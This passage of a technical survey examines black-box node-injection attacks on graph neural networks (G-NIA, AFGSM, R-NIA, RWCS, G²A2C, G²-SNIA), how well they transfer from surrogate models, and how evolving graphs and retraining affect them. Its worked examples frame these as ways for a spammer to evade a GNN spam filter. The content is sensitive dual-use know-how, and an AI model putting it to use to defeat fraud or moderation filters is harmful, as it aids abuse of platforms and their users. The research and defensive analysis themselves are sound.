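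Results for individual victim models varied widely around these averages. In the group with the fewest links, TDGIA lowered the accuracy of a plain GAT from 59.88% to 42.40%, but that of a GAT with adversarial training only from 59.67% to 59.54%. To train the second model, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly injected nodes that attacked the training nodes, then updated the weights so that the model still classified the training nodes correctly. The model could not have memorised the test nodes, so its robustness is more convincing than a similar result in the transductive setting would be. They trained it against a simple gradient attack, and it also resisted TDGIA, which works differently. An attack designed for this particular model might still do better.

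### Do these attacks apply to evolving graphs?

Dai and colleagues write in their survey that recent black-box evasion attacks, including the one by Tao and colleagues, can be applied to node classification on evolving graphs, but they cite no experiment on such a graph. Tao and colleagues did not run one either. They used fixed samples of Reddit and ogbn-products, along with the largest connected component of Citeseer, and split the nodes at random rather than by date.

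A limited search found no direct test of single-node injection on an evolving graph. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, from July 2026, still defines the problem on a single original graph.

The claim is reasonable if it only means that an attacker could run the attack on such a graph. When a new account appears, he can add it to his copy of the graph, run the surrogate to get the account's representation, and give that to the generator. With discrete attributes, he could write the fake profile before the target account exists, because AFGSM's choice of words doesn't depend on the target's links.

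The attack may not succeed as often on new nodes. Tao and colleagues expect G-NIA to work on unseen nodes only if they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training targets. A random split roughly satisfies this condition, but accounts opened later may not, because they start with few or no links and may discuss topics that hardly appear in the training data.

New accounts should be easier targets, at least at first, because they have few links. If an account has no contacts, the one-layer GCN gives half the weight to the account and half to the injected node, so the prediction flips if the injected node's own margin is below −1.

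### When links arrive after the injection

The one-layer example can also show how long an attack might last. The spam account $t$ has two spam contacts, $a$ and $b$, and the attacker has linked an injected account $v$ to $t$. Suppose $v$'s own margin is −2.5, slightly more negative than the required −2.12. The network then changes in one of the ways below. Every new contact of $t$ has degree 4, counting its link to itself, and each spam contact's own margin is +1.

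| Change after the injection | Weight of $v$ | Margin of $t$ | $v$'s own margin must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.354 | −0.13 | −2.12 |
| $t$ gains one spam contact | 0.316 | +0.08 | −2.75 |
| $t$ gains three spam contacts | 0.267 | +0.42 | −4.07 |
| $v$ gains one contact | 0.289 | +0.03 | −2.60 |
| $t$ gains one genuine contact (own margin −1) | 0.316 | −0.37 | −1.34 |
| $a$ gains five contacts | 0.354 | −0.22 | −1.89 |

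One more spam contact is enough to undo the attack. One new link to the injected account, such as a follow from a stranger, is also enough, because the GCN then gives that account less weight. But growth can also help the attacker, because a new genuine contact pushes $t$ the way he wants, and $a$ loses influence on $t$ as it becomes better connected.

An attacker can prepare for growth by making the injected node more extreme than it has to be. With discrete attributes, the word limit caps how extreme the node can be. The 33-word fake paper from the earlier example had an own margin of −3.3, so it would still work after the target gained one contact of its own class, but not after two, when the threshold is −3.41. Continuous attributes usually leave more room, which is one reason G-NIA might last longer on Reddit than on Citeseer.

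How much the graph's later growth matters depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who needs the wrong label only once, such as when a shop checks a new seller, can inject the node just before the check and ignore later changes. A spammer who wants to stay hidden for months needs the attack to work every time the filter runs. The published success rates measure whether an attack works immediately after the injection, so they fit the one-time check much better than the repeated filtering.

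### When the operator retrains

An evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack once the operator retrains the model on a graph that contains the injected node. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (2024) tests injection in both settings and notes that, in the poisoning setting, the injected nodes change how the GNN maps attributes to classes.

A single node among thousands probably changes that mapping very little, but the other new data may matter more. If spam and genuine accounts begin to use more similar language, and retraining cuts the average effect of the injected node's words by 40%, the node's margin shrinks from −3.3 to −1.98, which is no longer enough to change the prediction for a target with two contacts. If moderators have already labelled the target as spam, retraining also directly penalises the wrong prediction that the attacker caused.

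Nettack had a slightly higher success rate after retraining, but the only new data in that comparison came from the attacker. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether retraining on a month of new accounts, posts and labels would help the operator.

The attacker also controls the injected account, so he can respond by training a new surrogate on the current graph and rewriting the profile. A defence that relies on retraining would have to make the attack fail faster than he can repair it. G-NIA can produce new attributes in milliseconds, though its generator may itself need retraining.

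### Attacks on temporal graph networks

An operator might also use a temporal GNN, which takes into account when each link formed. *LoReTTA* (2025) distinguishes discrete-time graphs, a series of snapshots, from continuous-time graphs, a stream of timestamped interactions. Saving a network's graph every night produces a discrete-time graph, while logging every message as it happens produces a continuous-time one.

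Researchers have attacked models of both snapshot-based and continuous-time graphs, but under conditions quite different from single-node injection. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (2025) reviews several of these attacks. TGA, an evasion attack, chooses its changes separately for each snapshot, while TD-PGD sums gradients across snapshots to make its changes more consistent over time. Both need full access to the victim model. T-SPEAR adds false links to a continuous-time graph before training and relies on calculations that need white-box access.

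LoReTTA is also a poisoning attack. Its changes have to be plausible in time as well as in structure. For example, it adds links only in periods when the accounts involved were active, and it preserves each account's number of links. Keeping that number fixed would rule out ordinary injection, which always gives the target an extra link.

The task usually differs too. *Spear and Shield* (2023), which introduced T-SPEAR, attacks link prediction, where the model estimates whether two nodes will interact. The paper uses this task because most research on continuous-time models does. An attack that stops a model from predicting a message between two accounts isn't evidence that a new follower could change either account's label.

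The order of events also limits what an injected node can do. In a temporal graph, information travels only along time-respecting paths, in which each link is at least as recent as the one before. Suppose $a$ messaged $t$ on Monday and the attacker's account messages $a$ on Tuesday. A two-layer GCN that ignores dates would pass the attacker's attributes through $a$ to $t$, but a temporal model that follows the order of events would do so only if $a$ contacted $t$ again later. A direct link to $t$ avoids this problem, so an attacker limited to one edge has even more reason to attach it to the target.

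## When an attack on the surrogate carries over to the victim model

OPTI and G-NIA came close to a 100% success rate on the same GCN that supplied their gradients. But a black-box attack has to transfer, meaning that a node designed on the surrogate must also change the victim model's prediction. In published tests, transfer ranges from almost complete to barely better than no attack, and the type of attributes seems to account for much of the difference.

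### How to measure transfer

The victim model's misclassification rate is a poor measure of transfer because it includes mistakes the model made before the attack. It is better to compare the damage to each model. If $M$ is the misclassification rate, the damage to the victim model relative to the surrogate is

$$T = \frac{M_{\text{victim}}^{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{victim}}^{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{surrogate}}^{\text{attacked}} - M_{\text{surrogate}}^{\text{clean}}}$$

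Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, use the term "transfer ratio" for the increase in the victim's error divided by the increase in the surrogate's. If an attack raises the surrogate's error from 20% to 80% and the victim's from 25% to 55%, the ratio is 30/60, or 50%.

The ratio may be low because the attack depends on details of the surrogate, or because the victim is hard to attack even for someone who can see its parameters. Dividing instead by the damage from an attack designed directly on the victim helps distinguish the two cases.

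Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, also compare a transferred attack with a direct one, but they use the victim's accuracy:

$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{transfer}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{specific}}}$$

A score of zero means the transferred attack did as much damage as one designed for the victim, and higher scores mean worse transfer. Because the formula leaves out clean accuracy, it can make a useless attack look good. In the experiments on Cora, a direct attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73.52% to 69.72%, so a transferred attack with no effect would have scored about 0.05, which looks close to perfect.

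### G-NIA against unknown model types

Tao and colleagues trained G-NIA on a GCN surrogate and used the nodes it generated to attack a GAT and an APPNP model. The attacker doesn't know the victim's type, parameters or outputs. The table compares the results with those of generators trained directly on each victim. The last two columns give the transferred attack's damage relative to its damage on the GCN surrogate and relative to the direct attack's damage. All other figures are misclassification rates on test nodes.

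| Data set | Victim | No attack | Direct attack | Transferred from GCN | Relative to surrogate | Relative to direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GAT | 8.45% | 99.85% | 94.60% | 94% | 94% |
| Reddit | APPNP | 6.65% | 91.05% | 99.85% | 102% | 110% |
| ogbn-products | GAT | 24.34% | 93.23% | 95.00% | 91% | 103% |
| ogbn-products | APPNP | 18.58% | 98.67% | 99.14% | 104% | 101% |
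| Citeseer | GAT | 21.09% | 73.70% | 36.49% | 24% | 29% |
| Citeseer | APPNP | 19.91% | 41.47% | 28.91% | 14% | 42% |

Transfer was almost complete on Reddit and ogbn-products, which have continuous attributes. APPNP made fewer mistakes than the surrogate before the attack, so it had more correct predictions that the attack could turn into errors. Ratios slightly above 100% therefore don't necessarily mean that the attack was better suited to APPNP than to the surrogate.

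In three of these four cases, the transferred attack beat the direct one. A generator trained on APPNP could in principle produce the same nodes as one trained on a GCN, so its training must have found a worse solution. A GCN may be easier to train a generator on. The direct attack is therefore a useful comparison but not an upper limit on how well a transferred attack can do.

On Citeseer, which has discrete attributes, most of the attack's effect did not carry over to the victim models. The generator made the GCN surrogate misclassify 85.55% of test nodes, but it raised the error rate by only 15.4 percentage points over the clean rate on the GAT and 9.0 on APPNP.

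A direct attack added only 21.6 points of error on APPNP, compared with 63.5 on the GCN, so much of APPNP's low ratio reflects its own resistance to attack. A direct attack on the GAT added 52.6 points, but the nodes designed on the GCN failed to exploit most of that weakness.

The surrogate helped little on Citeseer. Tao and colleagues also tried a simple baseline, copying the attributes of a random paper from the class most likely to replace the correct one. This gave misclassification rates of 24.41% on the GAT and 22.80% on APPNP, only about 12 and 6 points below those of the trained generator.

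AFGSM did slightly better than G-NIA on Citeseer, with 38.63% on the GAT and 30.09% on APPNP. With 422 test nodes, these leads amount to nine nodes and five nodes, which is too few to show that AFGSM transfers better. Its results on the other two data sets were clearly worse than G-NIA's:

| Data set | AFGSM on GAT | AFGSM on APPNP | Relative to GCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 45.83% | 33.38% | 62% and 44% |
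| ogbn-products | 74.85% | 67.65% | 78% and 76% |
| Citeseer | 38.63% | 30.09% | 28% and 16% |

The test by Tao and colleagues limits only what the attacker knows about the victim model, although they call it the most limited black-box scenario. They used the same split of the nodes throughout, so the surrogate and the victims appear to have learned from the same labels. Transfer would be harder under the rule in *Navigating the Black Box* that the attacker and the operator share no labels.

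### Does shared message passing explain transfer?

GCN, GAT and APPNP all spread information along edges, so an injected neighbour can affect the target node in each model. But the models weight that neighbour differently.

Suppose a spam account $t$ has two spam contacts, each of which has two further spam contacts with no other links. The attacker links a new account $v$ to $t$. To isolate the effect of message passing, suppose also that all the models agree on every account's own margin, which is +1 for each existing account. The table compares a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, a similarly simplified two-layer GAT that happens to weight all neighbours equally, and APPNP with a 10% chance of returning to the start at each step of its random walk.

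| Victim model | Weight of $v$ in the prediction for $t$ | $v$'s own margin must be below |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.265 | −3.45 |
| GAT with equal weights | 0.188 | −4.33 |
| APPNP | 0.169 | −5.85 |

A new account whose own margin is −4 would flip the GCN's prediction but not the other two models' predictions, while one at −6 would flip all three. APPNP is the hardest to attack here because it also collects information from accounts more than two steps away, as well as $t$'s own information after it has passed to other accounts and back. The direct attacks on Citeseer gave the same order, with the GCN the easiest to fool and APPNP the hardest. Tao and colleagues also suggest APPNP's longer reach as a reason for their weaker result.

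The GAT's misclassification rate on Citeseer was 73.70% under the direct attack but only 36.49% under the transferred one, and message passing alone doesn't explain the difference. A gap this large suggests that the two models had learned to use words differently. If both had associated the same words with each class, the best words for fooling the GCN would also be about the best for fooling the GAT, although in a GAT a node's attributes also affect how much attention it receives. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* gives the same reason for expecting gradient-based injection to transfer poorly, namely that the importance of each attribute varies between GNNs.

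### Shared weight directions

Mafi and colleagues offer a mathematical account of this idea. They study attribute changes to existing nodes rather than injection. An attacker adds a matrix $\Delta X$ to the attributes, with a limit $\gamma$ on the sum of its squared entries, and wants to move the model's scores as far as possible. For an $L$-layer GCN without ReLUs, the scores change by $\hat{A}^L \Delta X W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. They prove that an optimal change is

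$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\ \frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\|\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}\|_2}\ w_1^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The fraction determines how much to change each node, and $w_1$ determines which attributes to change and in what proportions. Mafi and colleagues call this split the separation principle, because the first part depends only on the graph and the second only on the weights.

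The graph part follows from a short calculation:

$$\hat{A}\,\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\mathbf{1} = \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

A change spread over the nodes in this pattern passes through each layer at full strength. No other pattern can grow from layer to layer, so the attacker can't do better, however many layers there are. The other part, $w_1$, is the attribute direction that $W$ amplifies most (the leading left singular vector of $W$).

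Node degrees are the same for every model trained on the same graph. Mafi and colleagues therefore argue that an attack of this kind should transfer to the extent that the models also share $w_1$. They tested this with SepAttack, which applies the formula to a two-layer GCN and then uses the changed attributes against GAT, GraphSAGE, APPNP and JKNet (which combines the representations from all its layers).

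With continuous attributes, transfer was nearly perfect, with ratios of 97.5–101.6% on the citation network Cora-ML and 99.5–103.8% on Pubmed. For Cora and Citeseer, which have binary attributes, the paper summarises the range as 21–69%, but its detailed results run from 20% to 73%.

This resembles G-NIA's pattern, but the match is only suggestive. SepAttack can change the attributes of every node, including the target, whereas G-NIA adds one neighbour. SepAttack's attribute changes also appear to have been continuous even on the binary graphs, so they could take values that no real list of words could have. The comparison is also partly between weak and strong attacks, because the same budget lowered the GCN's accuracy much less on the binary graphs (17.2 points on Cora and 12.5 on Citeseer) than on Cora-ML (57.4) and Pubmed (43.7).

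The separation principle may also be relevant to injection in another way. For a single target node, Mafi and colleagues derive a different attribute direction, with entries proportional to $W_{ic} - W_{iy_t}$, where $c$ is the competing class and $y_t$ the true class. AFGSM uses the same differences to choose the injected node's words. A node designed on the surrogate should therefore transfer if the victim has learned similar differences, which is a narrower condition than sharing $w_1$.

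The evidence that models share weights in this way is indirect. Mafi and colleagues report no comparison of $w_1$ across architectures and seem to infer the agreement from the transfer it is supposed to explain. A strong attack could also produce ratios near 100% without close agreement, for example by pushing most nodes into the same class on every model.

Their ablation does show that the attribute direction is essential. On Cora-ML, the best graph pattern with a random attribute direction lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The best attribute direction with a random graph pattern lowered it by 11.2 points, and the best pattern and best direction together lowered it by 57.4 points.

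Binary attributes do not prevent transfer altogether. Mafi and colleagues also ran two gradient attacks, the one-step FGM and the 40-step PGD-40. Their transfer ratios on Citeseer are below, with G-NIA's for comparison, though G-NIA used a smaller version of the graph.

| Attack designed on a GCN | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|
| G-NIA, one injected node | 24% | 14% |
| SepAttack | 22% | 20% |
| FGM | 63% | 57% |
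| PGD-40 | 66% | 64% |

Gradient attacks may transfer better than SepAttack because they use many attribute directions, while SepAttack relies on a single one that the victim may not share. Another suggested explanation is that gradient attacks optimise again at each step, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason, since FGM takes only one step and does almost as well as PGD-40.

### A flatter surrogate

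An attack may also transfer badly because it exploits quirks the surrogate happened to learn in training. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, try to avoid this with R-NIA (resilient node injection attack), which changes the surrogate before designing the injected nodes.

Training may leave the surrogate in a sharp minimum, where a small change in the weights would raise the loss steeply. R-NIA deliberately moves the weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that increases the training loss:

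$$\tilde{\theta} = \arg\max_{\|\theta' - \theta\|_2 \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta'})$$

The attacker then uses $f_{\tilde{\theta}}$ to design the injected nodes. Jain and Dutta set the radius $\rho$ to 0.2. They found that larger values lowered the surrogate's accuracy and made transfer worse.

The experiments tested evasion with up to 200 new nodes and 500 edges. The table shows the victim's accuracy after two versions of the attack, which differ only in whether they change the surrogate's weights. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

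| Data set | Weights moved | GCN to GCN | GCN to GAT | GAT to GCN | GAT to GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | no | 21.02% | 22.89% | 23.01% | 21.63% |
| Cora | yes | 20.41% | 21.96% | 22.54% | 21.01% |
| Citeseer | no | 19.44% | 21.03% | 21.87% | 20.87% |
| Citeseer | yes | 18.45% | 18.98% | 18.86% | 18.64% |

Moving the weights helped in all eight cases, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. On Cora, the gains were about the same whether or not the surrogate and victim shared an architecture. On Citeseer, they were somewhat larger when the architectures differed.

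Other parts of the method mattered far more. With a GCN as the surrogate, adding a term that made the search explore further from its random starting point lowered the accuracy of a GAT on Cora from 35.42% to 22.89%. The complete R-NIA lowered accuracy to 18.43% on the same test and 15.02% on Citeseer. Much of its success on other models therefore comes from finding a stronger attack before transferring it.

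The evidence for the explanation is also limited. Jain and Dutta compared the loss curvature of two independently trained GCNs and found that the largest curvature values differed. Changing the surrogate's weights slightly made the two curvature profiles more alike. This supports the explanation for models of the same type, but a GCN and a GAT have different parameters, so a point in one model's weight space has no exact counterpart in the other's.

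### Why the attributes matter so much

R-NIA's results on Citeseer complicate the contrast between continuous and discrete data. Even without shifting the surrogate's weights, R-NIA left GCN and GAT victims with accuracies less than two points apart, while G-NIA lost most of its effect when transferred to a GAT. However, R-NIA's injected nodes don't have to resemble word lists. R-NIA keeps each attribute within the original data's range, but it doesn't round values to 0 or 1 or limit how many can be non-zero. Poor transfer on discrete data may therefore have less to do with what the models learned from word lists than with the restrictions on the attributes an attacker can choose.

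To transfer, an attack must lower the margin further than the surrogate requires. Suppose the victim responds to the attributes only partly as the surrogate does, so that an injected node's own margin is half as large on the victim. In the earlier Citeseer example, the fake paper had 33 words, each of which lowered its own margin by 0.1. Its own margin would be −3.3 on the surrogate but only −1.65 on the victim, which is not enough for a target with two neighbours and a threshold of −2.12.

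A Reddit post has 602 continuous attributes. If each could lower the own margin by only 0.02, the total change would be about −12 on the surrogate and −6 on the victim, which is still more than enough. The surrogate was equally wrong in both cases, but the attacker with continuous attributes could succeed despite the error.

AFGSM's results on Reddit fit this account. Its injected nodes fooled the GCN surrogate much less often than G-NIA's did, and they lost a larger share of their effect when transferred to the GAT and APPNP, even on the same data. Continuous attributes help only if the attack uses them well. G-NIA was trained to minimize the target's margin, so it probably pushed many targets well past the point where the surrogate's prediction flipped.

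R-NIA is weaker evidence for this explanation because it also injected up to 200 nodes, which gives the attacker more freedom too, and aimed to lower accuracy over the whole graph. A direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would keep Citeseer and the single injected node, raise the word limit step by step, and measure how much of the damage transfers at each limit.

### Choosing the surrogate

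Most of these attacks use a GCN as the surrogate, which may not be the best choice. Wu and colleagues tested transfer among eight architectures, including GCN, GAT, APPNP and GraphSAGE. Attacks designed on a GAT transferred best, while those designed on most other models transferred weakly. GAT and APPNP were the victim models most robust to transferred attacks, and the GCN was easy to fool.

Wu and colleagues' transfer test has limited relevance to single-node injection because they edited existing edges and retrained each victim on the changed graph. They used Mettack, a poisoning attack meant to lower overall accuracy, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They also used the ATR measure, which ignores clean accuracy and can hide large differences in damage.

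Jain and Dutta tested injection after training, which is a closer comparison, and their results show no advantage for GAT as the surrogate. In the table above, attacks from a GAT to a GCN left the victim about as accurate as attacks in the other direction. The best surrogate may therefore depend on whether the attacker edits edges or designs attributes.

Any surrogate's decision boundaries may differ from the victim's. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* gives this as a reason to learn from the victim's outputs instead, which the next section covers.

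An attacker who can't query the victim model could hedge by designing the node on several surrogates at once. This helps with image classifiers. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), a standard ensemble attack's average success rate against eight victim models was 40.6% with three surrogates and 45.2% with four. A limited search found no comparable 2025 or 2026 test on graphs, though one may exist.

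For single-node injection, the attacker would look for attributes that lower the target's margin on a GCN, a GAT and an APPNP surrogate at once. With continuous attributes, the attack has little room to improve, at least against the victims Tao and colleagues tested. It has more room on Citeseer, but the word limit would still apply, and words that work on all three surrogates may be weaker on each than the words G-NIA chose for the GCN alone.

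## Attacks that use no surrogate

An attack designed on a surrogate works only if the surrogate's gradients point roughly the same way as the victim model's. Suppose the word "thesis" counts towards "genuine" in the surrogate but slightly towards "spam" in the real filter. An attacker who relies on the surrogate adds the word to his fake account's profile, which makes the target node look more like spam. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) make this their main objection to surrogates in *Let Graph be the Go Board*, arguing that attacks lose much of their effect when the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's.

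*Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* directly measures how much an attack's success rate drops when it relies on a surrogate. The attack, GB-FGSM, adds words to the injected node one at a time, always choosing the word with the largest gradient. It stops if the victim model predicts the class chosen by the attacker. The table shows GB-FGSM's average success rate with gradients from Nettack's linear surrogate, then with the victim's own gradients.

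| Data set | GCN | SGCN | TAGCN | GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.2% → 76.4% | 81.7% → 85.4% | 67.9% → 73.7% | 47.3% → 54.8% |
| Citeseer | 78.3% → 81.7% | 83.1% → 87.7% | 75.1% → 83.6% | 47.0% → 62.4% |
| DBLP | 75.7% → 76.4% | 84.3% → 86.0% | 61.2% → 68.1% | 68.8% → 72.2% |

Using a surrogate makes the attack at most 3.4 percentage points less successful against a GCN, but 15.4 points less successful against GCNII, a deeper variant, on Citeseer. So the objection is sound, though differences in architecture are only part of the problem. SGCN, a GCN without the ReLU, is much like the surrogate, but the attack still loses 1.7 to 4.5 points against it. Two models of the same type can learn different weights. All three data sets also have discrete attributes, for which G-NIA's nodes transferred worst.

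An attacker without a surrogate can either rely only on what GNNs have in common, which is how they spread information over the graph, or query the victim model and learn from its answers.

### Choosing nodes from the graph alone

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) takes the first approach. The attacker edits the attributes of a few existing nodes to make the model misclassify as many nodes as possible across the graph, without seeing the model's parameters or outputs. The attacker adds the same vector $\varepsilon$ to the attributes of every edited node, so the main decision is which nodes to edit.

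The method uses a random walk on the graph. At each step the walk either stays at its current account or moves to one of that account's contacts, all with equal probability:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1/\tilde{d}_i & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are linked or } i = j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{d}_i$ is again the number of account $i$'s contacts plus one. These probabilities are also the weights in a GCN layer that takes a plain average, so $L$ layers correspond to $L$ steps of the walk. Without ReLUs, the weight of account $i$'s attributes in the prediction for account $j$ is exactly $[M^L]_{ji}$.

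To deal with the ReLUs, Ma and colleagues assume that every path through the network is active with the same probability $\rho$. Adding $\varepsilon$ to account $i$ then changes the scores of account $j$, on average, by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H_j] \approx \rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\;\varepsilon W$$

where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. For the loss of account $j$ they take its highest score minus the score of its true class, which is zero when the prediction is correct. They also assume that each class, and each kind of mistake, is equally likely for every account. A given change in scores then has the same expected effect on the loss whichever account it happens to, and a column of numbers $c$ can describe that effect. Adding up over all accounts gives

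$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mathcal{L}] \approx \left(\rho\,\varepsilon W c\right) \sum_j [M^L]_{ji} = C\, I_i, \qquad I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}$$

The attacker doesn't know $C$, but $C$ is the same for every account, so he can rank the accounts by $I_i$ alone. Ma and colleagues call this score the random walk column sum (RWCS). It is similar to PageRank, which uses an endless walk with restarts instead of one of $L$ steps.

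One example uses a network of nine accounts and a one-layer model. Accounts $g$ and $h$ are linked to the same four contacts. Account $k$, in a separate part of the network, has two contacts.

| Account | Calculation | $I_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| $g$, and likewise $h$ | 1/5 + 4 × 1/3 | 1.53 |
| Each contact of $g$ and $h$ | 1/3 + 2 × 1/5 | 0.73 |
| $k$ | 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 | 1.33 |
| Each contact of $k$ | 1/2 + 1/3 | 0.83 |

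If the attacker can edit two accounts, RWCS picks $g$ and $h$.

### Why the loss rose but the errors did not

Ma and colleagues tested RWCS by editing 1% of the nodes. They excluded roughly the best-connected 10% because an attacker is unlikely to control celebrity accounts. On Citeseer, the GCN's loss rose almost linearly with the strength of the edits, as the derivation predicts, but accuracy soon stopped falling. At the strength used for their main results, RWCS lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9%, while editing random nodes lowered it to 71.3%. Against one version of JKNet on Cora, RWCS did worse than random selection, lowering accuracy only to 71.2%, compared with 68.8% for random selection.

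In the nine-account example, one pair of edits has a higher total score than another but causes fewer errors. Suppose the model misclassifies an account once edited accounts supply at least 0.3 of its input. Account $g$ supplies 0.33 of the input to each of its four contacts, so editing $g$ flips all four. Editing $h$ as well raises the edited share to 0.67 for the same four accounts, which are already misclassified, so no new predictions flip. Editing $g$ and $k$ instead lowers the total score from 3.07 to 2.87 but also flips $k$ and its two contacts, for seven errors instead of four.

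The loss in the derivation has a related flaw. It is zero for every correctly classified account and stays at zero when scores change slightly. So, to first order, the predicted increase comes entirely from accounts the model already misclassifies.

GC-RWCS, the greedy correction, therefore counts how many accounts a candidate can influence and ignores those already covered:

1. In each row of $M^L$, replace the 30 largest non-zero entries with 1 and everything else with 0.
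2. Pick the permitted account with the highest column sum.
3. Set to zero the rows of all accounts that this choice influences.
4. Rule out its direct contacts as further choices, and return to step 2.

In the example, the attacker picks $g$ first, which covers itself and its four contacts. The attacker picks $k$ next because it adds three accounts, while $h$ adds only itself. On Citeseer, GC-RWCS lowered the GCN's accuracy to 65.1%, and on Cora it lowered JKNet's from 86.2% to 52.7%. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's depth. Ma and colleagues used $L = 4$ throughout, against GCNs with two layers and JKNets with seven.

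### Twenty GCNs in a surrogate-free attack

The follow-up replaces the greedy rules with a more principled version. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, show that, under the same assumption about ReLUs, editing a set of nodes $S$ makes the model misclassify node $j$ when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the margin of $j$ on the clean graph divided by how effectively $\varepsilon$ pushes $j$ towards a wrong class. This is the same kind of threshold as the 0.3 in the example. With these thresholds, the attack becomes influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few people in a network so that as many others as possible adopt something from them.

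The attacker doesn't know the thresholds, so he treats them as random. If they follow a uniform distribution with upper limit $a$, the best set is the one that maximises

$$\sum_j \min\left(\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji},\ a\right)$$

Influence beyond $a$ does not count toward the objective. With $a = 0.3$ in the example, $g$ contributes 1.4, after which $h$ would add 0.2 and $k$ would add 0.9. RWCS is the special case without a cap. The objective is submodular, meaning that each node adds less the more nodes are already in the set, so picking the best node at each step is guaranteed to do reasonably well.

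On Cora, this method lowered a GAT's accuracy from 87.7% to 55.9%, slightly below the 57.5% that GC-RWCS reached. Editing random nodes lowered accuracy to 71.5%, so the choice of nodes accounts for about half the drop.

The other half depends on $\varepsilon$, and here the method does use surrogates. Ma and colleagues trained 20 GCNs on data splits different from those of the victim models, averaged the GCNs' gradients over all nodes, and selected the 2% of attributes with the largest averages. They call these GCNs proxy models, but they are surrogates, because the attacker trains them to find out which attributes will fool the victim. The 2020 experiments had used the victim models' own gradients for this step, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that this was not completely black-box. In both papers, the gradients stand in for the domain knowledge they expect a real attacker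 to have. A spammer may well know which words look suspicious, but neither experiment tests how well an attacker could choose attributes from such knowledge.

The follow-up also adds or subtracts 10 from each selected attribute. In Cora, each attribute marks a word as present or absent, so no real paper could have such values. An injected node with attributes within the usual limits would have far less influence.

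The structural part of this work helps little with single-node injection, because the attacker links the injected node directly to the target. The attack's success then depends entirely on the node's attributes, and $M^L$ contains no information about them.

### Injection as a series of decisions

Queries can supply the missing information about attributes. G²A2C, the attack of Ju and colleagues, is closely related to the GA2C generator described earlier. Its attacker has the graph and the attributes, needs no training labels, and can see the scores that the victim model returns. Ju and colleagues treat the injection as a Markov decision process, a series of steps in which each decision depends only on the current situation:

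- **State:** the part of the graph around the target node, including whatever the attacker has added so far.
- **Action:** creating a node with certain attributes, or linking it to an existing node.
- **Reward:** how far the last link moved the victim model away from its original prediction.

If $p_s$ is the probability that the victim gives to its original prediction after step $s$, the reward for the next link is

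$$r_{s+1} = \ln p_s - \ln p_{s+1}$$

with a bonus if the prediction flips. Creating the node earns nothing, because an unconnected node cannot affect the target.

The attack uses advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train two networks. The actor proposes the node and its links, and the critic predicts the total reward that the actor will collect. If the critic predicts 0.5, training makes the actor's choices more likely in similar situations when the actual total is 1.2, and less likely when it is 0.2. The gradients run only through the attacker's own networks. The attacker needs only numerical outputs from the victim, and so doesn't need to know what kind of model it is.

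By injecting one node with one edge, G²A2C made a GCN misclassify 98.7% of test nodes on Reddit and 97.4% on ogbn-products, which have continuous attributes, but only 49.4% on Citeseer and 36.3% on Cora, where the attributes are discrete words. Because G²A2C uses no surrogate, some of the difficulty of attacking with word attributes comes from the attributes themselves or from searching through them, rather than from a mismatch between surrogate and target.

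### One node and a chosen class

G²-SNIA also learns from queries, but it tries to have the target classified as a class the attacker chooses. The injected node's one edge always goes to the target, so the generator chooses only the node's words. It adds them one at a time until it reaches the largest number of words in any existing paper.

The reward for each word is the change in $\ln q$, where $q$ is the victim's probability for the chosen class. Suppose a spam filter gives a fake profile a 5% chance of being genuine, and adding the word "thesis" raises this to 20%. The reward is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If "library" then raises it to 60%, the reward is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the total factor by which $q$ increased, so the generator gets feedback on every word but is still trained to produce the best complete profile. A single reward at the end would not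 show which of the 54 words had helped.

G²-SNIA trains with proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the generator's choices. The generator takes as input a summary of the target's surroundings and a summary of the chosen class, averaged over all nodes that the victim model assigns to that class. Computing the class summary requires a predicted label for every node in the graph before the training queries begin.

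G²-SNIA's results are very close to those of an attacker who has the victim's gradients. In all twelve combinations of data set and victim model in the opening table, it either beat white-box GB-FGSM or finished less than half a percentage point behind. Against GCNII on Citeseer, it reached 62.1%, compared with 47.0% for GB-FGSM on the surrogate. Against a GCN on Cora, the surrogate attack was already so strong that queries added less than a percentage point.

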